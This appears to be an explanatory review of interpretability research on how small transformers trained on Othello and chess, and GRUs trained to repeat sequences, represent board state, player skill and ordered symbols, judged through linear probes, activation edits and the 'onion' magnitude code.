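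Chawla and colleagues found such a correction. The MLP in the fourth layer writes a signal about squares where the two boards differ, and one attention head in the fifth layer passes it on. They gave the network move lists that were legal in both games and measured the probability it assigned to next moves legal in only one. Moves legal only in Classic received 48% of this probability. Steering these components raised that share to 68% in one direction and lowered it to 1% in the other.

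The network trained on Classic and DelFlank mostly does not keep two separate boards. Of 20 million random DelFlank games, only about 19 would still be legal in Classic after ten moves, so training rarely rewards the network for tracking both boards. When the researchers gave it longer move sequences that were legal in both games, the fifth-layer probe was about 99% accurate for the Classic board but only 67% for the DelFlank board. Steering the second layer towards DelFlank raised the DelFlank accuracy to 77%. The researchers trained each model only once, so the exact layers may vary between runs.

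### Traces of illegal moves

A board label describes a position, and different move histories can lead to the same position. Othello-GPT also encodes which discs the last move flipped, which can't be determined from a single board. Cao and colleagues looked for an encoding of whether the last move was legal.

They took games made of random legal moves and replaced one move with an illegal one. The illegal move was on a filled square, on an empty square where neither player could capture, or on a square where only the opponent could capture. The earlier moves were the same in each comparison. A linear probe on the activations at the replaced move told legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. A probe that separated legal moves and the three kinds of illegal move was 78% accurate, compared with 25% for guessing.

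The network trained only on legal games, so it had no obvious reason to learn a label for illegal moves. Moves on filled squares were the hardest class for the four-way probe, even though they are the easiest to detect from the input, where the same token appears twice. This suggests that the network didn't learn such a label. The probe may instead pick up side effects of an unfamiliar input.

Results from a second method that needed no labels fit this reading. Cao and colleagues measured how far the residual stream moves from one position in the list to the next, and found that it tends to move less than usual around an illegal move. Given one illegal and one legal move, a detector based on this distance ranked the illegal one as more suspicious 68% of the time. The rate was about 76% when the illegal move was on an empty square but captured nothing, and about 60% when it was on a filled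 square. Every legal move flips at least one disc, so the network may have less to update after a move that flips nothing.

They have not tried editing the activations along the legality directions, and they leave questions about cause and effect to later work. Nanda and colleagues showed that Othello-GPT uses information about flipped discs when it predicts a move, but nobody has yet shown this for the legality information.

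## Chess models and the player to move

Othello is unusually symmetric because both players follow the same rules and all discs are the same kind. Chess has six kinds of piece, and pawns move in opposite directions for the two players, so a relative board simplifies a network's computation less than it does in Othello. Chess also has a huge supply of human games. After the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games learned a poor representation of the board, Karvonen used human chess games to test whether a network can learn to represent a board from games that people played to win.

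### Two networks trained on human games

Karvonen suspected that the championship network had been trained on too few games. He trained two transformers to predict the next character in 16 million games, about 120 times as many, from the public database of the chess website Lichess. Both have a residual stream of 512 numbers and eight attention heads per layer. The smaller network has 8 layers and 25 million parameters, and the larger has 16 layers and 50 million parameters.

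The smaller network's moves are legal 99.6% of the time and the larger one's 99.8%. Against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish, the smaller network scores roughly half of the points and the larger one roughly two thirds. Karvonen checked a random sample of 100 games, and by the tenth turn none of them matched a game in the training data, so the networks are not repeating memorized games.

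### Separate probes for White's and Black's turns

Karvonen's linear probe sorts each square into 13 classes, one for empty and 12 for the pieces. A chess move takes several characters, and halfway through "Nf3" it is unclear whether the probe should output the old board or the new one. Karvonen avoided this by reading the activations just before a move begins, at the full stop after the move number on White's turns and at the space before the move on Black's. Following the Othello result, he wanted probes for "mine" and "theirs", so he trained one set of 64 probes on White's turns and another on Black's.

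He trained the probes on 10,000 games and tested them on another 10,000. At the best layer, they were 99.1% accurate on the smaller network and 99.6% on the larger one, compared with about 75% on untrained networks. Empty squares do not explain the high accuracy, because the F1 score was at least 0.97 for every kind of piece, compared with 0.47 to 0.69 on untrained networks. The best layer was the sixth of 8 in one network and the twelfth of 16 in the other, although one might have expected the deeper network to finish computing the board just as early and use its extra layers to choose a move.

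The paper doesn't compare these probes with a single probe for white and black. Karvonen, in *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, a post about an earlier round of the same work, does:

| Probe | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separate probes for White's and Black's turns | 98.0 to 99.2%, depending on the network |
| One white/black probe for all turns | 86% |
| Probes on untrained networks | about 71% |

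He concluded from this that the chess networks also use "mine" and "theirs". He guessed that a network learns one "program" for choosing a move from a board and reuses it for both players.

### Deleting a piece

To test whether the networks use the board, Karvonen deleted pieces from it. He let the network choose a move, for instance a pawn from c2 to c3, and subtracted the probe's direction for "my pawn on c2" from the residual stream. The text of the game stayed the same. He then sampled five moves and checked whether they were legal on a board without that pawn. Over 5,000 positions, the share of legal moves was:

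| Network | Edited board, no intervention | Edited board, after intervention | Original board, after intervention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers | 41.0% | 90.4% | 81.8% |
| 16 layers | 40.5% | 92.0% | 85.4% |

Without the intervention, most moves are illegal on the edited board because the network often moves the removed piece. The drop in the last column from almost 100% is a good sign, because the network now treats the square as empty and starts to move other pieces onto it.

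After Karvonen deleted the pawn on c2, the probe's readings of the other pawns also became less distinct. Part of the remaining 8% error rate comes from using the same edit strength in every position. When he searched for the best strength for each position, about 98% of moves were legal, which he treats as an upper bound.

Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, repeated the deletion on a different network and added a control that the Othello edits lacked. They trained a 12-layer transformer on 94 million Lichess games and measured how much probability it gave to moves that were legal on the edited board. The probe's edit raised this share from 41.0% to 88.8%. The control, an edit using a random vector of the same length, left the network's top choice unchanged in 98.75% of cases, compared with 0.05%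 for the probe's edit.

Balogh and Jelasity reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026). They trained 24 chess transformers and tested them against opponents designed to provoke illegal moves. One opponent always chose the legal move that made a linear probe misread the board most badly. If the network depended on what the probe reads, this opponent should have been effective at provoking illegal moves.

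This opponent was weaker than one that moved at random. Against a network trained on 16 million Lichess games, and starting after 20 random moves, it forced an error in 8% of games, compared with 24% for random play. In Balogh and Jelasity's main tests, when the network did make an illegal move against this opponent, about four times in five the move was also illegal on the board that the probe read. In those cases the information was present, but the network didn't act on it. Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the boards they extracted play no causal role in most of their models.

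The choice of layer helps reconcile the two sets of results. Balogh and Jelasity probed the last layer, while Karvonen tried his deletion one layer at a time in the smaller network. It worked best at the fifth of the eight layers, where 85.5% of the moves were then legal on the edited board, compared with 7.7% at the first layer and 42.5% at the last.

At the last layer, the edit has almost no effect. By then the network has probably computed a move from the board, and the board that a probe can still read there is left over from earlier layers. We should therefore expect Balogh and Jelasity's result at that layer, and it isn't evidence against the middle layers using the board.

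### When "mine" and "white" are the same label

All of this supports the claim that chess networks represent the board internally and use that representation. There is much less evidence than in Othello on whether the representation is relative to the player to move.

On White's turns, every white piece is "mine" and every black piece is "theirs". A probe trained only on those turns therefore learns the same weights whether its labels are mine/theirs or white/black. On Black's turns the names swap, but the two sets of labels still divide the pieces in the same way. The 99% accuracy shows that a linear probe can read the pieces on each player's turns, but it would be just as high if the network stored white and black.

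The deletions don't settle it either. Both studies removed a piece that the network was about to move, which always belongs to the player to move. Even if the network stored only "mine" and "theirs", a white/black probe trained on both players' turns could learn a direction for "a knight, whoever owns it", and subtracting that direction would delete the knight. The Othello edits were more informative because one fixed vector had to make a disc black on some turns and white on others. A comparable chess edit would change a piece's owner, using the same vector on both players' turns.

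Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, used sparse autoencoders to look for features without choosing labels first. These networks rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. They report that the directions they could interpret usually describe the position relative to the player to move, such as "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned". To avoid complications from this, they used only activations from immediately before White's moves, when the two descriptions mean the same thing.

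The remaining evidence is the 86% score of the single white/black probe. If the network stored colour along fixed directions, one probe for all turns should have done about as well as two, so the low score is evidence against a board stored in terms of white and black.

How low is 86%, though? Nobody has published a floor for chess like the one Garg computed for Othello. A rough estimate is possible from figures that Balogh and Jelasity report for the same collection of Lichess games, which imply that a little over a third of the squares hold a piece on average. If all the errors of the 86% probe fell on those squares, it was right on about three in five of them. A probe that could read the kind of piece but not its owner would probably do better than that, since it could guess the colour from the square. (Most pieces in White's half of the board are white.)

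So the single probe seems to have lost more than colour information. One possible reason, separate from the labels, is that the probe has to read the network at two different characters, a full stop on White's turns and a space on Black's, and the network may arrange its information differently at each.

Training one probe on all turns with the labels "mine" and "theirs" would separate these explanations. Nanda and colleagues trained such probes for Othello, as did Baldwin. If a chess version also scored around 86%, the cause would be the mixing of turns rather than the labels. No published chess study appears to report this test.

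*CheckersGPT* (Joshi, Sharma and Modi, 2024) has the opposite gap for checkers, because it did not test black and white labels. It used relative labels, taken from the Othello work, for both players' turns and reached an accuracy of about 88%.

### Networks where white and black labels work

In other chess networks, a single probe that labels pieces white or black works well on both players' turns. Balogh and Jelasity trained one on all turns, using a network trained on Karvonen's Lichess games, and it classified 97.0% of squares correctly. Its accuracy was 91.8% on squares that were occupied or that it predicted were occupied. Davis and colleagues also labelled pieces white or black and sampled both players' turns. Their linear probes read the board reliably, and were most accurate at about the seventh or eighth layer.

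These results make it hard to maintain that chess transformers in general store only a relative board. The networks differ from Karvonen's in several ways, and any of the differences could matter:

- Their notation gives the starting square as well as the destination (e2e4), with one token per square.
- Their residual streams have 768 numbers instead of 512.
- Balogh and Jelasity trained their probes on five times as many games, and always read the last token of a completed move, so the probe did not have to cope with full stops and spaces.

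The 97% also needs a baseline, because a probe could get many colours right by guessing from the square even if the model's board were purely relative. Balogh and Jelasity's probes became less accurate on pieces later in the game, when more pieces have left their own side. This drop is consistent with guessing, but also with the board becoming harder to track. It would help to know how often the probe named the right kind of piece in the wrong colour, but they do not report this.

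The researchers also trained some networks to predict both moves and the board, with pieces labeled white or black. Linear probes were essentially perfect on the networks trained with the larger sets of games, so a transformer can represent an absolute chess board linearly if training rewards it. The extra training made almost no difference to how easily opponents could provoke an illegal move.

### Pawns and the reflected board

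Swapping the color of every disc and the player to move leaves the legal moves in Othello unchanged, but the equivalent swap in chess can change them because white and black pawns move in opposite directions. A white pawn on e2 can move to e3 or e4. If the pawn is black and it is Black's turn, it can only move to e1, where it becomes another piece.

To get an equivalent position, we also have to reflect the ranks, the rows of the board numbered from White's side. Rank 1 changes places with rank 8, rank 2 with rank 7, and so on. The white pawn on e2 becomes a black pawn on e7, which can move to e6 or e5, the reflections of e3 and e4.

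Write $R$ for this reflection, and let $-B$ be the board $B$ with all colours swapped. As before, $t$ is $+1$ if White is to move and $-1$ if Black is (in Othello, $+1$ stood for Black), and $L$ is the set of legal moves. Then

$$L(-RB, -t) = R\,L(B, t),$$

provided that the players also exchange their castling rights, the permission to make a special move with king and rook. Reflecting twice changes nothing, so Black's legal moves are

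$$L(B, -1) = R\,L(-RB, +1).$$

In words, we swap the colours, reflect the board, find White's moves, and reflect them back. Othello needs no reflections.

The order of the files, or columns, can't be reversed. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which tests how language models judge chess positions, notes that a left-right reflection puts the kings on the d-file, where they can't castle. It removes some castling rights in 349 of its 500 pairs of positions for this reason. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) attributes the whole effect of the board's orientation to pawns and castling. In an endgame without either, labeling the pieces "mine" and "theirs" would be enough, as in Othello.

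The labels "mine" and "theirs" therefore remove less duplication in chess than in Othello. A neuron that detects "my knight on f3 can go to e5" works for both players, but one that detects "my pawn on e2 can go to e4" works only for White. A network that combined relative labels with the actual squares would still need separate pawn rules for each player.

If the network also reflected the ranks on Black's turns, it could use the same rules for both players. But the game text uses the actual square names, so the network would have to reflect the ranks when it reads Black's position and again when it writes Black's move. Karvonen's guess that the network uses one program for both players would require this, at least for pawns.

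### A test that could tell the codes apart

A probe trained only on White's turns can distinguish between these possibilities if we run it on Black's turns. Take the probe's direction for a white knight on f3:

| How the network stores the board | What the direction would detect on Black's turns |
|---|---|
| White and black, actual squares | a white knight on f3 |
| Mine and theirs, actual squares | a black knight on f3 |
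| Mine and theirs, ranks reflected | a black knight on f6 |
| Unrelated codes for the two players' turns | nothing consistent |

Nanda did a simpler version for Othello, where the probe for one player's turns worked fairly well on the other's after he swapped its black and white outputs. No published study appears to report such a test for chess. The test should not be hard to run, because Karvonen has released his code, data and models. It could even be done without the new games, by checking which direction in the Black-turn probes is most similar to "white knight on f3" in the White-turn probes.

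One feature that Karvonen and colleagues found with sparse autoencoders hints at a reflected board. It was active when there was a knight on e2 or e7. In their examples, it responded to a black knight on e7 on White's turn and to a white knight on e2 on Black's turn. They suggest that it may mean "opponent's knight on the e-file, one square from the opponent's back rank", which corresponds to the third row of the table. They call such readings subjective, and a single feature doesn't show how the network stores the other pieces.

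A reflected board would also help to explain the score of 86%. A single probe for f3 would have to read the place for f3 on White's turns and the place for f6 on Black's. Because it can't switch between them, it would confuse the two squares and make errors about whether f3 is empty, as well as about the colour of any piece there.

### Engines that receive a relative board

Many chess engines don't have to learn to see the board from the perspective of the player to move, because their designers turn the board so that this player is always at the bottom before the network receives it. Two examples are AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on the same ideas. Both take the position itself as input, as a stack of eight-by-eight grids. Leela uses 112 grids, according to *UniMaia* (2026): 13 for each of the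 last eight positions and 8 for other facts, such as castling rights.

In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) describe a transformer that has since been incorporated into Leela. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token and also receives a board flipped to the perspective of the side to move. The small engine that Braun (2026) trained from scratch in two and a half days, described in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, receives a flipped board as well. The benefit, according to *Finite Group Equivariant Neural Networks for Games* (2020), is that if designers turn and recolour the board so that White is always to play, left-right reflection is the only symmetry the network still has to respect.

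A probe for "mine" and "theirs" would succeed even on the raw input to these networks, so its success would not be evidence of what they learned. A linear probe for white and black could perform poorly, because colour is again the product of owner and turn, and Leela receives whose turn it is in a separate grid.

The input to Karvonen's networks identifies squares by their actual positions on both players' turns, so if the networks reflect the board on Black's turns, they learned to do so from the text of the games.

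### The skill of the players

Karvonen also found a variable that isn't part of the board, an estimate of the players' strength. Lichess gives each player an Elo rating, a number that rises with playing strength. The networks' input text doesn't include these ratings, but strong and weak players choose different moves, so an estimate of their strength should help to predict the next character.

Karvonen trained a linear probe to predict White's rating from activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on an untrained network. This was hard to interpret because most of the players had similar ratings, so he then used a probe only to separate players rated below 1550 from those above 2050. It was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network and 88.6% on the smaller one, compared with about 70% on untrained networks. Accuracy was highest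 at the last layer, well after the layer where accuracy for the board state peaked. Karvonen suggests that the network estimates skill alongside the board state and uses the estimate at the end, when it selects a move.

An Othello experiment by Baldwin gives reason for caution about skill probes. He generated games in which the players preferred moves near one corner, trained a network on them, and probed it for which corner they preferred. The probe reached 99% accuracy, but a probe on a network that had never trained on biased games reached 93%, because the positions of the discs reveal the corner. When he edited the corner preference, the old preference never fully disappeared. A skill probe could likewise detect signs of strong play in the position, even if the network hasn't computed skill.

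The chess interventions worked better. Karvonen averaged the activations over 2,000 games between strong players and 2,000 between weak ones, and took the difference as a skill vector. He added it to the network's activations or subtracted it, and had the network play 5,000 games in each setting against Stockfish's weakest level. These are the win rates, with draws counted as half:

| Network and start of game | No edit | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
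|---|---|---|---|
| 8 layers, normal start | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 16 layers, normal start | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 8 layers, after 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |
| 16 layers, after 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The drop after subtraction is weak evidence by itself, since many kinds of damage make a network play worse, although over 98% of its moves remained legal. The improvement after addition is stronger evidence. It is small from a normal start, but after 20 random moves the larger network wins 2.6 times as often. Karvonen's explanation is that random moves look like the work of weak players, so the network predicts more weak moves. Consistent with this, his skill probe classified 99.4% of games with random openings as low-skill.

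## Recurrent networks that store a sequence by magnitude

Csordás and colleagues found small recurrent networks that store the expected variables in a code no linear probe can read. These networks, which repeat sequences of symbols, are the best evidence that a network can use such a code. Othello-GPT's board also looked nonlinear until researchers changed the labels, but changing the labels doesn't let a linear probe read these networks.

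### The repeat task

Each network receives between one and nine symbols, chosen at random from a set of 30, and then a marker. After the marker, it has to output the same symbols in the same order. Each symbol it outputs becomes its next input.

Csordás and colleagues trained five networks at each of six sizes on a million random sequences and tested them on 5,000 others. The smallest networks had 48 numbers in their state and the largest had 1,024. The smallest networks repeated 95% of the test sequences without a mistake, the next size 97%, and the others essentially all of them.

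The networks use gated recurrent units (GRUs), a design from 2014 that controls how much of the state each new input overwrites. With $x_t$ for the vector of the current symbol and $h_t$ for the state, the update is

$$z_t = \sigma(W_z x_t + U_z h_{t-1} + b_z)$$

$$r_t = \sigma(W_r x_t + U_r h_{t-1} + b_r)$$

$$u_t = \tanh(W_h x_t + U_h (r_t \odot h_{t-1}) + b_h)$$

$$h_t = (1 - z_t) \odot h_{t-1} + z_t \odot u_t$$

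The function $\sigma$ maps each number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. The vector $u_t$ is a candidate for the new state. The update gate $z_t$ sets how much of the old state the candidate replaces, separately for each number in the state (each "channel"). The reset gate $r_t$ sets how much the old state influences the candidate.

By the time the marker arrives, the state has to contain the whole sequence. Csordás and colleagues tested three hypotheses about how it does.

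### One subspace for each position

Based on the linear representation hypothesis, they first hypothesized that each position in the sequence has its own subspace, a set of directions that stores only the symbol at that position.

To test it, they ran a network on two sequences and copied part of the state from one run into the other. Suppose the first sequence is k, d, m, c and the second is b, q, a, r. If they copy the subspaces for positions one and three from the second run into the first, the network should output b, d, a, c.

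The subspaces may not line up with individual channels, so the researchers kept the network fixed and trained a rotation of the state and an assignment of each rotated dimension to at most one position. The first row below gives the percentage of cases in which the network then produced the intended sequence, and the other rows give the results for the other two hypotheses.

| What the edit assumes | 48 | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
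|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| One subspace per pair of neighbours | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion representation | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

Separate subspaces for positions explain the networks with 512 or more channels. (The paper's introduction also counts size 128 here, but its own results give 1%.)

### Pairs of neighbouring symbols

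The second hypothesis was that the networks store pairs of adjacent symbols. The sequence b, d, a, c contains the pairs bd, da and ac. A network that has just output d, and receives it back as input, can find the pair that begins with d and output its second symbol. But the sequence b, d, a, d, c contains two pairs that begin with d, da and dc. The networks can repeat such sequences too, so they must also use some other information.

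Each symbol inside a sequence belongs to two pairs, so changing it means replacing both. Csordás and colleagues did this for one symbol at a time. The edit worked 97% of the time at size 256 and about half the time at size 128.

The evidence for pairs comes from sizes 128 and 256, where the two methods give different results. The comparison is a little uneven, because the test for positions replaced about half of the symbols at once. The 100% scores at the two largest sizes don't show that those networks store pairs, because an edit to a pair copies everything that an edit to a single position copies, plus the neighbouring symbol, so it should succeed wherever the simpler edit does.

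The researchers first looked for a variable other than the pair. As with "mine" and "theirs" in Othello, a linear method works once researchers use it to look for the right variable.

Probe scores alone would not have revealed the pairs. At size 256, a linear probe for the symbol at each position recovered the whole sequence 89% of the time, but swapping the subspaces for those positions mostly failed. These results are compatible because a linear probe can accurately read individual symbols from a network that stores pairs along separate directions. For example, it can detect whether the first symbol is d by adding up the scores of all the first pairs that begin with d.

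At sizes 48 and 64, neither linear method worked. One possible reason was that the method could not find small subspaces in a small state. To check this, the researchers trained networks that did not receive their own output while repeating. At size 64, the edit to pairs worked 95% of the time on these networks, so the method can succeed in a state that small. The control is much weaker at size 48, where the edit worked 18% of the time and the networks had not learned the task well.

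### Layers of an onion

The third hypothesis came from looking at the update gates. In a network with 1,024 channels, each gate closes abruptly, and different gates close at different points in the sequence. A channel keeps its value once its gate has closed, so each position ends up with its own channels. In a network with 64 channels, all the gates close gradually and together. This suggested that the small networks encode a symbol's position by how strongly they write the symbol, which is the onion representation.

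A small example shows how this can work. Let the symbol a be the vector $(1, 0)$ and b be $(0, 1)$, and let the network write the first symbol at scale 1, the second at 0.1 and the third at 0.01. The sequence a, b, a becomes

$$1 \cdot (1, 0) + 0.1 \cdot (0, 1) + 0.01 \cdot (1, 0) = (1.01,\ 0.1).$$

To read it back, the network finds the symbol that dominates the state, outputs it, and subtracts it at the scale at which it was stored:

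| State | Dominant symbol | Subtract |
|---|---|---|
| (1.01, 0.1) | a | (1, 0) |
| (0.01, 0.1) | b | (0, 0.1) |
| (0.01, 0) | a | (0.01, 0) |

These recurrent networks represent the expected variables, and only the encoding differs. The symbol a has the same direction in first place as in third, so no direction is specific to "a in third place".

The scales don't have to shrink by a factor of ten, but each symbol must outweigh everything stored after it. If each scale is $\gamma$ times the one before, the later symbols together can add up to at most

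$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1 - \gamma}$$

times the current one, which is less than 1 when $\gamma$ is less than one half. Csordás and colleagues built a simple model that works this way, with $\gamma = 0.4$. It adds each symbol to the state at a shrinking scale. When the repeating phase begins, the scale becomes negative and shrinks again, so each symbol that comes back as input gets subtracted. All five versions that they trained repeated every test sequence correctly.

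### How closing gates produce the scales

The GRU equations show how gradually closing gates can produce these scales. Suppose, as a simplification, that the candidate $u_t$ depends only on the current symbol. Symbol $t$ enters the state with weight $z_t$, and every later step multiplies what is already there by $1 - z$. After $L$ symbols, its weight is

$$w_t = z_t\,(1 - z_{t+1})(1 - z_{t+2}) \cdots (1 - z_L).$$

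Take three symbols and gates of 1, 1/11 and 1/111. The weights come out as

$$w_1 = \tfrac{100}{111}, \qquad w_2 = \tfrac{10}{111}, \qquad w_3 = \tfrac{1}{111},$$

which are the scales 1, 0.1 and 0.01 from the example, all multiplied by about 0.9.

If the gate stayed at 0.9 instead of closing, the weights would be 0.009, 0.09 and 0.9. The last symbol would have the largest weight, and the network would have to read the sequence out backwards. To repeat a sequence in its original order, the network needs gates that close fast enough to overcome this advantage of recent inputs.

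### Why ordinary probes fail

With two symbols and three positions, there are only eight possible sequences. The two numbers in the state always add up to 1.11, so the first number identifies the sequence:

| First number | Sequence |
|---|---|
| 1.11 | a, a, a |
| 1.10 | a, a, b |
| 1.01 | a, b, a |
| 1.00 | a, b, b |
| 0.11 | b, a, a |
| 0.10 | b, a, b |
| 0.01 | b, b, a |
| 0.00 | b, b, b |

A linear probe choosing between a and b can only put a threshold somewhere along this list. For the first position, a threshold at 0.5 classifies every row correctly. For the second position, the correct answer runs a, a, b, b, a, a, b, b down the list, so no threshold gets more than six of the eight rows right. For the third position, the correct answer alternates on every row, so a threshold gets at most five right.

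A nonlinear probe can use several thresholds, but the number it needs roughly doubles with each position. The correct answer changes once along the list for the first position, three times for the second, seven times for the third and 511 times for the ninth. Each ReLU unit in a single hidden layer can add only one bend to the probe's score along a line, so the probe would need about 510 units for the ninth position, all tuned very precisely. The real networks have more channels, which makes the problem less extreme. On Othello-GPT, by contrast, two hidden units per square are enough to compute a square's colour from its owner and whose turn it is. A decoder that reads one position at a time and subtracts what it has read can reuse one easy comparison for all nine positions.

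Csordás and colleagues measured this by training several decoders on the final states of networks with 64 channels. As a comparison, they trained the same decoders on networks of the same size that had learned the task without feedback. The scores are percentages:

| Decoder | Network trained with feedback | Network trained without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1 | 89 |
| Nonlinear probe | 4 | 95 |
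| New GRU, no feedback | 25 | 98 |
| New GRU, with feedback | 98 | 100 |
| Onion probe | 97 | 96 |

The onion probe uses a small nonlinear classifier to pick the dominant symbol, subtracts a learned vector for that symbol at a learned scale, and repeats. The probe and a new GRU that receives its own output both decode the onion code almost perfectly. Methods that predict all the symbols at once fail, and a GRU that decodes step by step without receiving its previous output also fails.

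The onion probe does just as well on the networks in the right-hand column, so its success doesn't show which code a network uses. The evidence is the difference between the columns, since linear and nonlinear probes fail only on the networks trained with feedback.

These scores must count whole sequences, because a random guess at a single symbol would be right 3.3% of the time and the linear probe scores only 1%. The linear probe may therefore have read the first symbol quite well and gone wrong after that. If the network uses an onion code, a linear probe's accuracy should fall with each position. Csordás and colleagues do not report accuracy by position, which would be an easy further test of their explanation.

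### Editing one layer of the onion

To show that the networks use this code, the researchers also edited it. In the example, replacing b in second place with a means adding the difference between the two symbols at the scale for second place:

$$(1.01,\ 0.1) + 0.1 \cdot \big[(1, 0) - (0, 1)\big] = (1.11,\ 0).$$

The result is the state for a, a, a. For the real networks, they learned one vector $e$ for each symbol and a scale for each position $j$:

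$$h' = h + s_j \odot (e_{\text{new}} - e_{\text{old}}), \qquad s_j = g \odot \gamma^{\,j} + \beta j + b.$$

Here $g$, $\gamma$, $\beta$ and $b$ contain one learned number per channel, so different channels can shrink at different rates. The edit produced the intended sequence 83% of the time at size 48 and 87% at size 64, compared with 0 or 1% for the linear methods. When the researchers fixed $\gamma$ and $\beta$ at 1, accuracy fell to 21%, so the edit depends heavily on how the scale changes with position.

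One concern with nonlinear methods is that they might succeed on almost any network. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that this can happen when researchers test whether a network carries out a given algorithm. If the maps between network and algorithm can be arbitrarily complex, any network matches any algorithm under fairly weak assumptions. In one experiment, such maps perfectly fitted language models with random weights.

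The onion edit has a much more restricted form. At size 64, it uses 2,176 numbers: 30 vectors of 64 numbers each, plus four numbers per channel. The linear method has about as much freedom, since it uses 2,016 numbers for a rotation in 64 dimensions and more to assign dimensions to positions. Greater flexibility is therefore unlikely to explain the gap between the onion edit's 87% and the linear method's 1%.

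The edit can still work on networks that use another code. Its accuracy was above 90% on the largest networks, which store positions in separate subspaces. Csordás and colleagues suggest that it can roughly imitate those networks' gates, which also close in order, by using a different rate for each channel. It reached only 41% on the 64-channel networks trained without feedback. The edit's success is therefore good evidence for an onion in the smallest networks, where the linear methods fail, but little evidence of which code the larger ones use. The code at size 128 remains unclear, because the edit to pairs explains about half of the cases there and the onion edit explains 89%.

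### Size and feedback

According to the researchers, training produces this awkward code because the network is short of space. A separate direction for every symbol at every position would require $30 \times 9 = 270$ directions (the paper says 300), which is a lot for 64 channels, while an onion needs only 30.

The paper's control experiment shows that lack of space can't be the whole explanation. Networks with 64 channels and no feedback solved the task just as well, and linear probes could decode 89% of their sequences, so 64 channels are enough for a largely linear code. No network trained without feedback learned an onion representation, whatever its size. Feedback seems to make the onion representation possible, since subtracting a symbol requires information about which symbol was just output. Lack of space probably matters more at 48 channels, where only the networks with feedback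 learned the task well.

The code also suits this task unusually well because the network always needs the symbols in order. To find the seventh symbol, it would have to remove the first six, so Csordás and colleagues don't regard the onion as a general way to store information.

Othello-GPT is unlikely to store its board as an onion representation, because its legal-move neurons read several squares at once. They could not do this if the network had to decode the squares one after another.

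Numerical precision also limits the number of layers. In the simple model with $\gamma = 0.4$, the ninth symbol has a scale of about 0.0007. Yet the GRUs learned the code easily even in a 16-bit number format in which values between 1 and 2 are about 0.008 apart. That spacing is too coarse to record such a small change. The researchers suggest that a network can make up for this by spreading the same information over many channels.

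They tested only GRUs. They expect other gated recurrent networks to use similar codes, and think transformers might too, because large language models have to fit a huge number of features into a fairly small residual stream. The work provides no direct evidence for either idea.

### Whether an onion counts as linear

The onion representation is a counterexample to the strong form of the linear representation hypothesis if "linear" means that each feature has its own direction. Lewis Smith, who separated the strong form from the weak one in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, had already warned that finding many linear features is not strong evidence that all features are linear.

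The onion representation is partly linear. Its state is a sum of vectors, one for each symbol and position, and a researcher can change a symbol by adding a vector. However, a linear method can't read the symbols from the state.

A note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) helps to separate these properties. It appeared before the onion result and responded to *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), which had found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Olah distinguishes the claim that each feature is a single direction from the claim that features behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and thinks the second matters more. It has two requirements:

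- Features combine by addition.
- Making a vector longer makes the same feature more intense.

A circular representation of the weekdays can satisfy both conditions, even though it is two-dimensional. An onion representation satisfies the first but not the second, because multiplying the vector for "b in second place" by ten gives the vector for "b in first place", which is a different feature.

Olah also considered a third requirement, that a linear function can recover a feature's intensity apart from some noise, but was not sure that it belonged in the definition. The onion fails this requirement too, for every position after the first. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) calls the property "linear accessibility" and proves that it is a stronger requirement than linear representation alone. If $k$ features are active at once, the number of dimensions needed for linear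 access grows nearly as fast as $k^2$. A classical result shows that roughly $k$ dimensions are enough if the decoder is unrestricted (ignoring logarithms in both cases). A network that can decode step by step may therefore be able to store much more in the same number of dimensions.

The onion also shows that editing a variable by adding a vector doesn't establish that the variable can be read linearly. For Othello-GPT's relative board, researchers have evidence from both edits and linear probes.

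### Replies and follow-ups

Later work mostly cites the onion as a counterexample without testing it again. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) include the onion paper among six with evidence of features that networks store nonlinearly. Several of the others concern circles or spirals in language models. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. The repeat task supports this, because the same feature is linear in a network with 1,024 channels and nonlinear in one with 64.

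Some citations overstate the evidence. For example, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) cites Csordás and colleagues for onion-like codes in recurrent networks and small language models, but they did not study language models.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025), which cites the onion as one motivation, comes closest to offering a new method. It describes a sparse autoencoder that extracts one feature at a time. The autoencoder selects the direction that best matches the activations, subtracts that component, and repeats the step on what remains. Ordinary sparse autoencoders extract all the features in one pass, so each feature must be detectable from the start. In tests on synthetic hierarchies and large vision models, this autoencoder found structure that the ordinary ones missed.

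It would not fully decode an onion, though. Given the state $(1.01, 0.1)$, it would select a and subtract the whole component in that direction, leaving $(0, 0.1)$. It would then select b and stop, so the second a would appear only as an extra 0.01 in the strength of the first. The GRU avoids this by subtracting a fixed amount for each position instead of the whole component.

*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) examined transformer heads that might encode a token's distance from the start of the text in the size of the vector they write. The size was only weakly related to position, and the heads instead used a smooth curve along fixed axes. This result concerns only how transformers represent position, so they could still store several symbols at different magnitudes.

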